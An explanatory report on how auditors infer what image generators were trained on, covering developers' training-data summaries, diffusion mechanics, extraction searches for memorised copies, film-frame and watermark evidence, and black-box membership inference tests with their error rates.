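# Inferring What Image Generators Were Trained On From Their Outputs

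## What outsiders can and cannot see of an image generator

An image generator is a program that makes pictures, usually from a written description called a prompt. Its developers build it by running a learning procedure on a very large collection of pictures and captions, called the training data, which largely determines what the program can draw. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Companies that sell image generators rarely publish their training data, so outsiders try to infer it from the pictures the programs produce.

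Outsiders have different reasons for wanting to know what an image generator was trained on. A photographer may want to know whether a developer used a portfolio without a licence, since a claim for payment could depend on it. Others worry about personal photographs, and researchers who study bias want to know who appears in the data and how often. Regulators are involved because European Union law requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that this summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

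### What companies publish

Public documents answer these questions only in outline. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for a commercial generator released in 2026, lists three sources of training data: information publicly available on the internet, information OpenAI obtains through third parties, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It names no dataset and gives no number of images.

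Google's account is longer but not much more specific. The European template has three bands for the number of training images, and the middle band runs from 1 million to 1 billion. The template also calls for the most relevant internet domains, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and its image models, lists none and instead describes publicly available websites in the educational, government, legal and research sectors. For one of those image models, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* refers readers to another model's card for the training data.

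Getty Images' *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* reports 479 million training images, all licensed, from Getty and the data partners of Bria, a developer of image models. A photographer cannot tell from that total whether a particular picture was included.

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin track these summaries using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Their list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has 80 summaries and 46 models for which they found none. They grade each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Adobe Firefly received C+ and B+. Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) received a D for transparency, the lowest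 of any image generator on the list. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI developers on disclosure, had given the company 0 for explaining how it acquires data (*Midjourney Transparency Report*). Midjourney's disclosure under Californian law, *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), opens with the purpose of the data, which is to teach the models visual patterns, artistic styles and the relation between pictures and words.

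### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Most research on inferring training data concerns diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from images. Training repeats one small exercise an enormous number of times. The developer's software takes a captioned image, picks a random step *t* on a scale that often has 1,000 steps, and mixes in the amount of random noise that belongs to that step. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe the mixture as a weighted sum of the image and the noise,

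$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 = \bar{\alpha}_t, \qquad b_t^2 = 1 - a_t^2$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are their positive weights. The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. If $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.25, for example, the mixture contains the image at half its original strength and noise at about 0.87 of full strength. A neural network receives the noisy image, the step number and the caption, and it has to predict the noise. The software measures the squared difference between predicted and actual noise,

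$$\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \right\|^2$$

with *c* for the caption and $\theta$ for the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters. It then shifts the parameters slightly to make that difference smaller, and moves on to another image.

To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and works backwards. The network predicts the noise, the software subtracts part of it, and the cycle repeats until an image remains. Some variants skip steps to save time. The prompt steers the process because the network uses a numerical version of the text at every step, through a mechanism called cross-attention. Many systems do all of this on a compressed version of the image, which an encoder produces and a decoder turns back into pixels at the end.

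Whatever a trained image generator retains of a training image is in its parameters, not in a stored picture file, and mostly takes the form of slightly better prediction of the noise added to that image than to a comparable image from outside the training data. Researchers call images in the training data members and other images non-members. A membership test, usually called a membership inference attack in the research literature, is a procedure for judging from a model's behaviour whether an image was a member.

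Image-to-image generation starts from a picture supplied by the user. The system compresses the picture, adds noise up to some intermediate step, and then removes the noise, guided by a prompt. A strength setting, usually between 0 and 1, determines that step. On a 1,000-step scale, a strength of 0.3 means starting around step 300, where much of the original survives and the result resembles it. At a strength of 1, the process starts from almost pure noise, so the supplied picture hardly affects the result.

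An auditor can use this feature to submit a suspect picture and measure how closely the output matches it. A common version of the test also alters the picture slightly beforehand, expecting the model to treat members and non-members differently. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the alteration often reveals little. The encoder turns a visible edit to the picture into a much smaller change in its compressed version, and the random noise then hides most of that change. In the paper's test on Stable Diffusion v1.5, a diffusion model with public parameters, the scores of members and non-members overlapped almost completely. The text's numerical version, however, enters every step without added noise, so small changes in wording do affect the output.

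### Pre-training and fine-tuning

The strength of the trace an image leaves depends heavily on how often the image appeared in training. Pre-training is the first stage of training, on a very large collection of images. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller collection, for instance to teach an existing model one painter's style.

Fine-tuning can repeat each image far more often than pre-training does, as some invented but plausible numbers show. If a developer pre-trains a model on 1 billion images and processes 3 billion in all, counting repeats, the model trains on each image about three times. If someone then fine-tunes it on 40 paintings and processes 8,000 images in all, it trains on each painting 200 times. After 200 repetitions, the model may well have memorised the paintings, meaning that it can reproduce them closely. After three, it has usually kept very little of any one picture,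 although a picture with many copies on the web is repeated more often during pre-training.

Qi and colleagues point out that researchers have commonly evaluated membership tests by fine-tuning an open model on a random part of a dataset and then checking whether the test could identify that part. The tests did well, but several later studies found that the same methods perform much worse on pre-training images, such as an artist's work that a crawler collected along with a billion other pictures.

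Outsiders cannot always tell which situation applies. Google describes a pre-training dataset of web documents, images and other media, followed by a post-training dataset that included human-preference data. It does not indicate which images were in each dataset.

### Current services may not be pure diffusion models

The description so far fits Stable Diffusion and many other systems, but it may not fit some of the largest current services. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as a native part of GPT-4o, a general model that also handles text, and as a different approach from OpenAI's earlier DALL·E generators. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image also builds on a general model, and Google DeepMind gives the size of its image output in tokens, the small units in which language models process text.

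Such systems may be autoregressive, meaning they produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, each predicted from the ones before, much as a language model writes text. A system could also combine the two techniques. Build Fast with AI (2026), a commercial blog and so a weak source, reports that OpenAI's researchers declined to say which approach GPT Image 2 uses.

An auditor cannot assume that a commercial service has a noise schedule or a strength setting. The auditor can still run a test that needs only prompts and finished pictures, but the error rates researchers measured on diffusion models may not apply.

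### The service around the model

A customer of a commercial service sees only the final output of several pieces of software, one of which is the model. The service may first check the prompt and refuse it. It may then rewrite the prompt to add detail or remove something risky before passing it to the model. Another filter inspects the finished picture, and post-processing adds markings or changes the file.

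OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much the other links can matter. The product has an instant mode and a thinking mode. In thinking mode, the system can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a researched image, so a detail in the picture may come from a web page found seconds earlier rather than from the training data. OpenAI ran the same set of provocative prompts through both modes, repeating them in thinking mode to collect enough cases. A grader judged that 685 of 3,112 instant-mode images (22.0%) broke the company's rules, against 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to the thinking model's training to turn such requests into harmless ones. Someone who used the number of violent outputs to estimate how many violent pictures were in the training data would get quite different answers from the two modes.

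The filters then remove part of the evidence. The checks on prompts and pictures together caught 658 of the 685 offending instant-mode images. In OpenAI's test of one version of the newer Images 2.5, the safety system blocked an unsafe image for 21.9% of provocative prompts, so a user would have received nothing. A generator's failure to return a picture of a person or subject is therefore poor evidence that the model never trained on it.

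Post-processing changes less, at least in this case. OpenAI attaches a record of the file's origin in C2PA, an industry format, and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind.

### Levels of access

The methods available to an auditor depend on how much of this chain the auditor can access. With full, or white-box, access, the auditor has the model's parameters and can compute its noise-prediction error on any image at any step. Anyone can have this access if the developer publishes the parameters. With partial, or grey-box, access, the auditor gets only some internal values, such as the noise predictions at intermediate steps. With black-box access, which is what commercial services offer, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs.

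Even full access to a model does not include its training data, which only the owner holds. In *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (2026), the owner of a music generator has the data, the parameters and the computing power, while the auditor can only submit prompts and collect the outputs. The situation is much the same for image generators. The auditor therefore studies shadow models, which are other generators whose training data is partly known, and looks for signs that an item was in the training data that may transfer to the closed model. The method also assumes that the owner has not deployed defences that adapt to such tests, which an outsider has no obvious way to check for a commercial service.

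Papers define the black-box setting differently. Qi and colleagues let their auditor submit only text prompts, but the auditor can use as many as needed and choose each one based on earlier results. Other black-box tests also require the auditor to submit an image, which is possible only if the service accepts one.

### Four questions an auditor may ask

People who ask what a generator trained on may mean any of four things, and evidence for one answer can be useless for another.

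The membership question, strictly speaking, is whether a particular image was used in training. It is the hardest question to answer for pre-training data because the answer depends on the trace left by a single picture.

*Was this collection used?* A photographer with 5,000 pictures on one website can test them as a group. This set-level membership test can combine signals that are too weak to be useful for single images. A positive result does not show that every picture in the group was used in training, since developers discard some of what they collect. Google, for example, describes removing duplicates and filtering for quality and safety.

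An auditor may want to know what proportion of the training pictures of doctors showed women. Researchers call estimating such proportions property inference. It uses totals over many outputs, so no individual training picture needs to be detectable in them.

*Did the data include another generator's images?* A company may want to know whether a rival trained on its output, and buyers may want to know how much of a model's training data was synthetic. Official summaries address these questions but don't settle them. In its summary for Muse Image, Meta (2026) reports using AI-generated data in training. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Data Summary* describes the text portion of the data as mainly image captions, some of them synthetic, but a synthetic caption can describe a real photograph.

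### Counting a test's errors

A membership test scores each image and flags those above a threshold. Researchers evaluate the test by running it on images when they already know whether each one was in the training data. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged as member | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Non-members | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of members that the test correctly flags, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The chance that a flagged image was a member depends on both rates and on how rare members are among the images tested.

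A lower threshold would correctly flag more members but also wrongly flag more non-members, so one pair of rates describes only one setting. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises all settings in one number, which is the probability that the test gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The member scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 78%. A test that guesses at random has an AUC of 50%.

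A test can have a good AUC and still be useless for supporting an accusation that a model was trained on a particular image. AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including those at which the test wrongly flags half of the images that were not in the training set. Many researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 1%.

Outsiders cannot fill in the table for a closed commercial model because they don't know which images belong in the first row. Researchers can fill it in for models such as the early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training images came from LAION, a public collection. The error rates that auditors quote for a commercial service usually come from models of that kind, and applying them to the service requires the further assumption that they carry over.

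## Outputs that reproduce training images

The clearest evidence that a developer trained on a picture is an output that matches it. Anyone can compare the two by eye, without the model's parameters or an error rate taken from another model. Such outputs are rare, so researchers have developed methods for finding them. A match also often proves less than it first seems to.

### Searching for copies

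Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, set the pattern for later searches. They worked mainly on Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose training images are public, so they could check each apparent copy against its original. Repeated images are the most likely to be memorised, so they searched 160 million training images with CLIP, a network that converts similar images into similar short lists of numbers, and picked out 350,000 that had near-duplicates. They used the captions of those images as prompts.

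The researchers generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all, starting each from different random noise. Different noise normally leads to a different picture, so if many outputs from one caption come out nearly the same, the model has probably memorised something. They flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 outputs were all nearly identical to one another.

Deciding what counts as near-identical took some care. The basic measure is the typical difference between corresponding pixel values,

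$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two images and $d$ is the number of values in each. By this measure, two unrelated pictures on the same grey background can look close. The researchers cut each output into 16 tiles and used the largest difference between corresponding tiles, so two outputs counted as close only if they were close everywhere.

The researchers compared the outputs with the training images only at the end. They found 94 outputs within a distance of 0.15 of a training image. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. They also checked the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye and found 13 more copies, for a total of 107. Clustering alone could identify 50 of the copies with no false positives. This is useful for closed models, because an outsider can cluster their outputs but can't check them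 against the training set.

The same search on Imagen, a Google model that was not public, found 23 reproduced training images using the 1,000 most duplicated captions. Carlini and colleagues attribute the higher rate to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset. The choice of captions may also explain some of the gap, since the 1,000 most duplicated are easier targets than a list of 350,000.

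Most of the images that Stable Diffusion copied appeared at least 100 times in its training data. But the search had started from duplicated images, so this does not show that copying requires duplication. The researchers then prompted Imagen and Stable Diffusion with the captions of the training images least like the others. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 it was tested on, but Imagen reproduced three of 500, and none of those three had a duplicate.

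In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues generated one picture from each of 9,000 captions and searched 12 million training images for the closest match to each. They scored the matches with SSCD, a network built to detect copied images, and saw a significant amount of copying above a score of 0.5. About 170 outputs (1.88%) scored above 0.5. None of them reproduced the picture its caption came from. Instead, a phrase in the caption had triggered a different memorised picture. For example, prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa about a fifth of the time.

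Here too, the closely copied images were duplicated more often in the training data, occurring 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random training image. The researchers searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so the true rate of copying was probably higher. For example, Stable Diffusion reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but outside the part they searched.

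A close match can also be a coincidence, particularly with small or simple pictures. Carlini and colleagues ran into this when they trained their own models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. With a strict limit of 0.05, nearly all the "copies" were blue skies and green landscapes. They solved the problem by asking whether one training image was unusually close compared with its neighbours:

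$$\ell(\hat{x}, x) = \frac{\ell_2(\hat{x}, x)}{\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y \in S} \ell_2(\hat{x}, y)}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the output, $x$ is a training image, $S$ contains the $n = 50$ training images nearest to the output, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A generated sky that is 0.06 from its nearest training image and about as far from fifty others scores around 2. A generated car that is 0.07 from its nearest training image and 0.2 from the others scores about 0.7, so it is more likely to be a copy even though its raw distance is larger. The same reasoning applies when a photographer finds an output that resembles one of their sunsets.

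### Product photographs and templates

Shopping sites contain many photographs that differ in only one region, such as the same room shown with forty different carpets. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that generators copy these pictures too, reproducing the room and varying the carpet. Webster called these copies template verbatims and found them with a search that needed about 2,000 times less computation than the one Carlini and colleagues used. The search works because a memorised caption tends to give a sharp picture after a single denoising step, while other captions give a blur.

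Removing near-duplicate images before training is a common precaution, but it doesn't eliminate template copies. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 did this, and Webster's count of exact copies fell from 71 in version 1 to 4 in version 2, while template copies fell only from 45 to 21. A duplicate filter probably misses many of the source images because each shows a different carpet, even though the room around it repeats many times.

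Webster also entered about 100 of the prompts into Midjourney v4 by hand. The service returned 2 exact copies, 8 template copies and 5 copies of training images other than the one whose caption was used as the prompt. Midjourney had not published its training data, but these outputs are evidence that its developers used at least some of the same web pictures as Stable Diffusion's developers, or copies of them. This does not establish that both used the same dataset, because the pictures were on the open web.

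When many images share a template, it is harder to tell which one a model trained on. In a test on Stable Diffusion 2, *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) reports that 1,184 of 1,576 outputs closely resembled at least one candidate image, but only 40 resembled the image whose caption was the prompt. The candidates included 65 photographs of the same room with different floors. From an output resembling these photographs, a flooring company could reasonably conclude that the model trained on its room, but not that it trained on any particular one of the 65.

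In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) found memorized templates without access to the training data. They collected 108 product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirt", from old snapshots of shopping sites and added patterns such as "Floral" or "Galaxy". They generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4, used software to mask the area where a shop would print the design, and looked for outputs that matched outside the masked area. They then traced the originals through Google Lens and the shops' pages. Of the 108 phrases, 43 gave at least one template, for a total of 67. Some outputs showed real people who had modelled T-shirts, although the prompts named nobody.

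The studies counted different things as copies, so their totals cannot be ranked against each other:

| Study | Model | What the researchers tried | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 350,000 captions, 500 outputs each | 107 near-copies |
| Carlini and colleagues | Imagen | 1,000 captions, 500 outputs each | 23 near-copies |
| Somepalli and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 9,000 captions, one output each | about 170 outputs above the similarity mark |
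| Webster | Midjourney v4 | about 100 captions | 15 copies, 8 of them templates |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 108 product phrases, about 100 outputs each | 67 templates |

### Newer models

Exact copies are much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicate training images. They are so rare in Stable Diffusion 2.0 that *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) covers only template copying for that model. Duplicates may not be the only cause of copying. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) found a second cause in how Stable Diffusion 1 handles short prompts. Its text encoder always takes 77 tokens and fills the empty places by repeating the end-of-text marker. That marker carries a summary of the whole prompt, so the model receives the same summary dozens of times.

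Kim and No tested 458 prompts that each reliably reproduced one training picture. When they blanked out the numbers representing the prompt's own words, the outputs still resembled the originals, with an average similarity of 0.42. When they blanked out the end marker and the padding instead, similarity fell to 0.04 and the pictures were no longer coherent. Replacing the padding with a neutral character and masking the end marker largely stopped the copying while preserving image quality. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses different padding, so it is hard to tell how much of its improvement came from cleaner data.

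Yarkoni and colleagues tried their product phrases on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX schnell and Midjourney v6.1, and found some template copying in each, though less than in older models. On Midjourney v6.1, "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" still produced pictures closely resembling a shop's photograph. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 they sometimes found only a trace, such as a person in a particular pose, which they recognised because they already knew the template from version 1.4. People who already know a template may also see traces of it that aren't there. The researchers tested their judgement on 70 volunteers, who generally agreed about which outputs contained copied elements, but most of the test cases were clearer than these.

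Training images may be easier to extract from generators that produce a picture token by token. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) describes recovering up to 698 training images from one such model in 5,000 attempts. The researchers had full access to the model and its training images, and they gave the model the first tokens of each picture to complete. An auditor can use this test to confirm a suspicion about a picture they already have, but customers of a closed service usually cannot supply tokens.

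These experiments have not kept up with new generators. Kim and No note that researchers have not yet examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX systematically for memorisation. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) lists Midjourney V8.2, FLUX 3 and GPT Image 2.5 among current generators, and nobody has tested any of them with a search as large as the 2023 one.

### Film frames from Midjourney and DALL-E 3

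Most evidence about commercial services has come from people typing prompts and recognising the results. The best-known tests are by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen. Their article *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2024) showed pictures from Midjourney v6 that were nearly identical to shots from well-known films. Some of their prompts named the film, but others named neither film nor character and still produced recognisable figures from *Star Wars*. The single word "screencap", with only routine settings added, returned pictures closely resembling film frames.

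The New York Times reported another test, in which Southen asked Midjourney for a screenshot of Joaquin Phoenix in the 2019 film *Joker*. Mind Matters' *Cyber Plagiarism* (2024) gives the prompt, which specified the actor, the film, the year and a widescreen format. Southen's request for a screenshot matters to who is responsible for the copy, but it has little bearing on the training data, because naming a film does not specify the actor's position or the lighting. The "screencap" results are stronger evidence, since that prompt contained almost no information about the picture.

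A near-exact frame is therefore strong evidence that the developer trained on that frame or a copy of it. A copy is plausible because stills from popular films also circulate in trailers, reviews, posters and fan pages. One output that Marcus and Southen presented as resembling a film frame actually matched a photo shoot by Hot Toys, a maker of collectable figures. They concluded that Midjourney had almost certainly trained on copyrighted material, but said they didn't know whether the company had licensed it.

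Marcus and Southen reported hundreds of examples from two weeks of work. They gave no rate because they did not count the prompts that produced none. Marcus later wrote that a journalist at Tom's Hardware had replicated the gist of the results.

Google's Nano Banana 2 can base its output on an image search, and ChatGPT's thinking mode can search the web, so a near-copy could come from a search result rather than the training data. Anyone repeating the tests now should use a mode without web search if there is one, and record which mode produced each output.

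### Characters without a source frame

DALL-E 3, which Marcus and Southen used through Microsoft's Bing, also drew recognisable characters from prompts that did not name them. The prompt "animated toys" produced a whole group. In 2026 VN.ai, a startup that checks generators for copyright problems, tested 15 popular models. All 15 still produced protected characters at least once without being given a name, according to the Russian film site Фильм Про, in *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*. Disney and NBCUniversal had sued Midjourney in 2025, and its v8.1 model performed worst in the test.

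Recognisable characters are much weaker evidence of what a model was trained on than matching frames are. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment with CommonCanvas-XL-C, which its developers trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences and on no imagery from Marvel, Disney or Lucasfilm. The model still drew recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. Its training collection did include pictures of some of these characters. People photograph costumes, toys, murals and theme parks, and a model can learn what Spider-Man looks like from those.

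A model can also combine what it has learned about a character into a new scene. 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes a "pixel-perfect" *Simpsons* scene that does not exist in the show. Carlini and colleagues saw the same thing with people. Stable Diffusion generated a recognisable photograph of Barack Obama, but the image's distance from every training image was above 0.3, twice the maximum they allowed for a copy.

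To infer that a developer trained a model on a film, an auditor needs a detail found only in the film, such as a frame's exact composition or a background that no poster or toy reproduces. Even then, the auditor should check whether a published still shows the same detail.

### Video generators

The Washington Post applied the same method to Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI had disclosed only that the training videos were a mix of publicly available and licensed data. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?*, the newspaper made hundreds of clips with short requests such as "universal studios intro". The results closely resembled the Netflix series *Wednesday*, the game *Minecraft* and the animated logos of Hollywood studios. Netflix and Twitch said they had no content partnership with OpenAI for training.

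That rules out one way the material could have entered the training data, but several others remain possible. The Post pointed out that people upload material to video platforms without the owner's consent, so a copied title sequence does not show that OpenAI obtained it from the studio or the streaming service. A reproduced logo is also weak evidence that a developer used whole films, because the same few seconds precede hundreds of films and appear in many uploads. A reproduced scene from the middle of one episode would be stronger evidence. OpenAI replied that it trains on publicly available data consistent with fair use and has safeguards against replicating the material.

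Video generators can copy the motion in a training clip as well as its content. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) measures the two separately and reports extracting training clips from several models with 500 prompts. A generated clip can repeat the movement of a training video with different people and scenery, which a viewer comparing single frames would miss.

Nobody can run the Post's prompts again on the same service. OpenAI announced the end of the Sora app and its API on 24 March 2026, according to *Sora (text-to-video model)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Once a service has shut down, the original prompts, files and dates may be the only remaining evidence.

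### Watermarks and signatures

Some outputs include a particular source's logo or watermark. Six open-source generators tested in *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for image and language models, tended to reproduce the "Getty Images" watermark, which also figured in Getty's lawsuit against Stable Diffusion's developer. The Post's clips from Sora included logos or watermarks of the NBA, TikTok and Twitch.

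A model learns a watermark because the same mark appears on a large number of otherwise different pictures. A garbled agency name across a generated image of a football match is therefore good evidence that the training data included many of the agency's watermarked pictures, but the scene may not correspond to any photograph. The watermark also suggests that the developer used preview images, since paying customers normally receive files without one. The previews may have come from the agency's website or from other sites that repost them.

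Artists' signatures are harder to interpret. Painters often sign in a lower corner, so a model trained on enough signed paintings may put a scrawl there whatever the style. If the scrawl is illegible, it suggests only that the training images included signed pictures. A legible name that appears repeatedly when the prompt does not mention the artist would be stronger evidence that the training images included that artist's work, though even that could come from posters or reproductions.

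A developer may have used watermarked sources even if its model produces pictures without watermarks. The DALL-E models and Kandinsky 3 did not reproduce the Getty watermark in the same tests, and *MMDT* gives data processing or fine-tuning as possible reasons. A developer could crop or filter watermarked pictures, or later train the model not to draw the watermark, and still have used other Getty pictures.

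### When a search finds nothing

Even a large search with the right captions finds few copies of training images. Carlini and colleagues chose the images most likely to be memorised and obtained 107 copies from 350,000 prompts, about one for every 3,300 prompts. A photographer whose picture appeared once or twice among a billion training images should expect to find no copy, even if the developer used it. The photographer may also not know the training caption, since a developer can replace the text that accompanied a picture on the web.

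Searches of small reference collections reveal even less. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compares 2,500 outputs from each model with 2,500 human-made images and reports no credible case of replication. It cites this as support for the view that the models create new combinations rather than repeat training examples. The result is reasonable evidence that the models weren't copying those 2,500 images on a large scale, but the search would have missed copies of any other images.

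Most outputs may not have an identifiable source. MIT researchers who developed a way to remove chosen examples from a trained model found that, with large datasets, there may often be no answer to whose work went into a generated portrait, according to the August 2026 WebWire press release *When AI art has no author*. Attribution, which means tracing an output to the training images that caused it, works best in the unusual cases where the model has memorised those images.

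Commercial services also block copies before anyone sees them. While Marcus and Southen were testing, a user found that DALL-E 3 had begun refusing a prompt that had earlier produced C-3PO, and Midjourney banned Southen's accounts. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) needed comparison pictures for ten images that Midjourney v6 appeared to have memorised, and switched from DALL-E to another generator because DALL-E would not draw many of the celebrities.

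Requests from rights holders have a similar effect. If a service suddenly stops producing a character, that character is probably still in its training data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI would block copyrighted characters in its Sora app if the owners asked. eWeek's *Sora 2 Can Generate Pikachu and Other Copyrighted Characters* argues that OpenAI more likely did this by changing the instructions around the model than by changing its training data, since it began asking studios about a week before the launch and could hardly have retrained in that time. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, which did much better in VN.ai's tests after studios sent legal demands, may be another example.

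A picture can also be identified as training data even if the model never reproduces it. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues generated about a million pictures and recovered 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection. A membership test on similar models, using the models' parameters and a set of shadow models, correctly identified about 70% of the training images at a false positive rate of 1%.

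## Membership tests in controlled experiments

An auditor can sometimes detect a training picture that the generator never reproduces, because the slightly better noise prediction that training leaves behind also gives a slightly better reconstruction. Suppose someone mixes a picture $x_0$ with noise up to step *t*, as in training, and then subtracts the noise the model predicts. The result is an estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the original, with an error of

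$$\hat{x}_0 - x_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta)$$

When $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.25, the error in the picture is about 1.7 times the error in the predicted noise. Whatever this factor is, halving the error in the predicted noise halves the error in the picture.

Commercial services return pictures but not the model's predicted noise, so a black-box test uses the model to try to reproduce the suspect picture and measures how similar the result is. Researchers have done this by prompting the model with the picture's caption, by requesting variations of the picture, and by using the picture as the starting point for a new one.

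### Generating from the caption

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Text-to-image Generation Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the auditor has the picture but not the caption the developer used. A captioning program writes a description, the auditor submits it as a prompt, and the generator returns a single image. Software then converts both pictures into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a picture shows. A small neural network uses the embeddings to classify the original as a member or non-member. To train that network, the auditor needs some pictures known to be members and some known not to be.

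This network classified 98% of pictures correctly when tested on a diffusion model trained on 400 million LAION images. A version that compared pixels instead of embeddings was about 71% accurate. Accuracy was 99.9% on DALL-E mini, a small public generator that produces pictures token by token.

Membership probably explains little of these scores. For the diffusion model, the members were faces from LAION and the non-members were faces from two research collections, COCO and Visual Genome. The best version gave the network the embedding of the suspect picture as well as that of the generated one. The network could therefore have learned to tell LAION pictures from COCO pictures without using the generator's output.

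*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (Pang and Wang, 2025) turned the idea into a more careful test. The auditor uses the picture's caption, or has a program write one, and submits it several times because each output starts from different noise. An image-recognition network converts the original and each output into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Software then averages the cosine similarity between the original's embedding and each output's embedding. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A high average suggests that the picture was in the training data.

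The auditor still has to decide what counts as a high similarity, and Pang and Wang use a shadow model to do so. The auditor fine-tunes the shadow model on similar pictures, records the similarities for its members and non-members, and trains a classifier on them. The auditor then applies this classifier to the suspect model, so the test can work without any confirmed members of that model's training set. The shadow model can have a different design from the suspect model. When Pang and Wang used Kandinsky to calibrate a test of Stable Diffusion, the AUC on COCO photographs fell by at most three percentage points.

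By default, Stable Diffusion v1.5 was fine-tuned on 100 pictures for 500 epochs, or passes through the whole set. On a collection of captioned celebrity portraits, the AUC was 93% or 94%, and the test flagged between 53% and 60% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. With 100 members and 100 non-members, that rate corresponds to one wrongly flagged picture.

Performance rose with the number of epochs and fell as the researchers enlarged the fine-tuning set from 100 pictures to 1,000, although some versions still had a success rate above 60% at that size. On the portraits, machine-written captions did about as well as the real ones if the researchers first adapted the captioning program to similar pictures. With an unadapted program, the success rate on the portraits dropped by nearly 30%.

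Pang and Wang also tried the test on seven fine-tuned models from Civitai, a site where people share image generators. Each model imitates an artist or style. For the Van Gogh model, the average similarity was 0.92 for pictures in his style and 0.44 for unrelated pictures. This is good evidence that the model learned to imitate Van Gogh, but it doesn't show that any particular painting was in the training set. A model trained on half of his paintings would probably also produce close imitations of the other half. To test for a particular painting, researchers would need to compare it with Van Goghs that the model had not trained on.

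### Averaging variations of the picture

Some services offer image-to-image generation, which returns variations of a submitted picture. *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDiffuse, a test that uses this feature. The auditor submits the same picture ten times, averages the ten outputs pixel by pixel, and measures how far the average is from the original. If the distance is below a threshold, the test classifies the picture as part of the training set.

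Averaging helps because it reduces the part of the model's error that changes randomly with the noise and leaves the bias, the part that is in the same direction each time. A fully trained model should have little bias on its training pictures, since a small adjustment to its parameters could remove that bias and reduce the training error, but it has had no such correction on other pictures.

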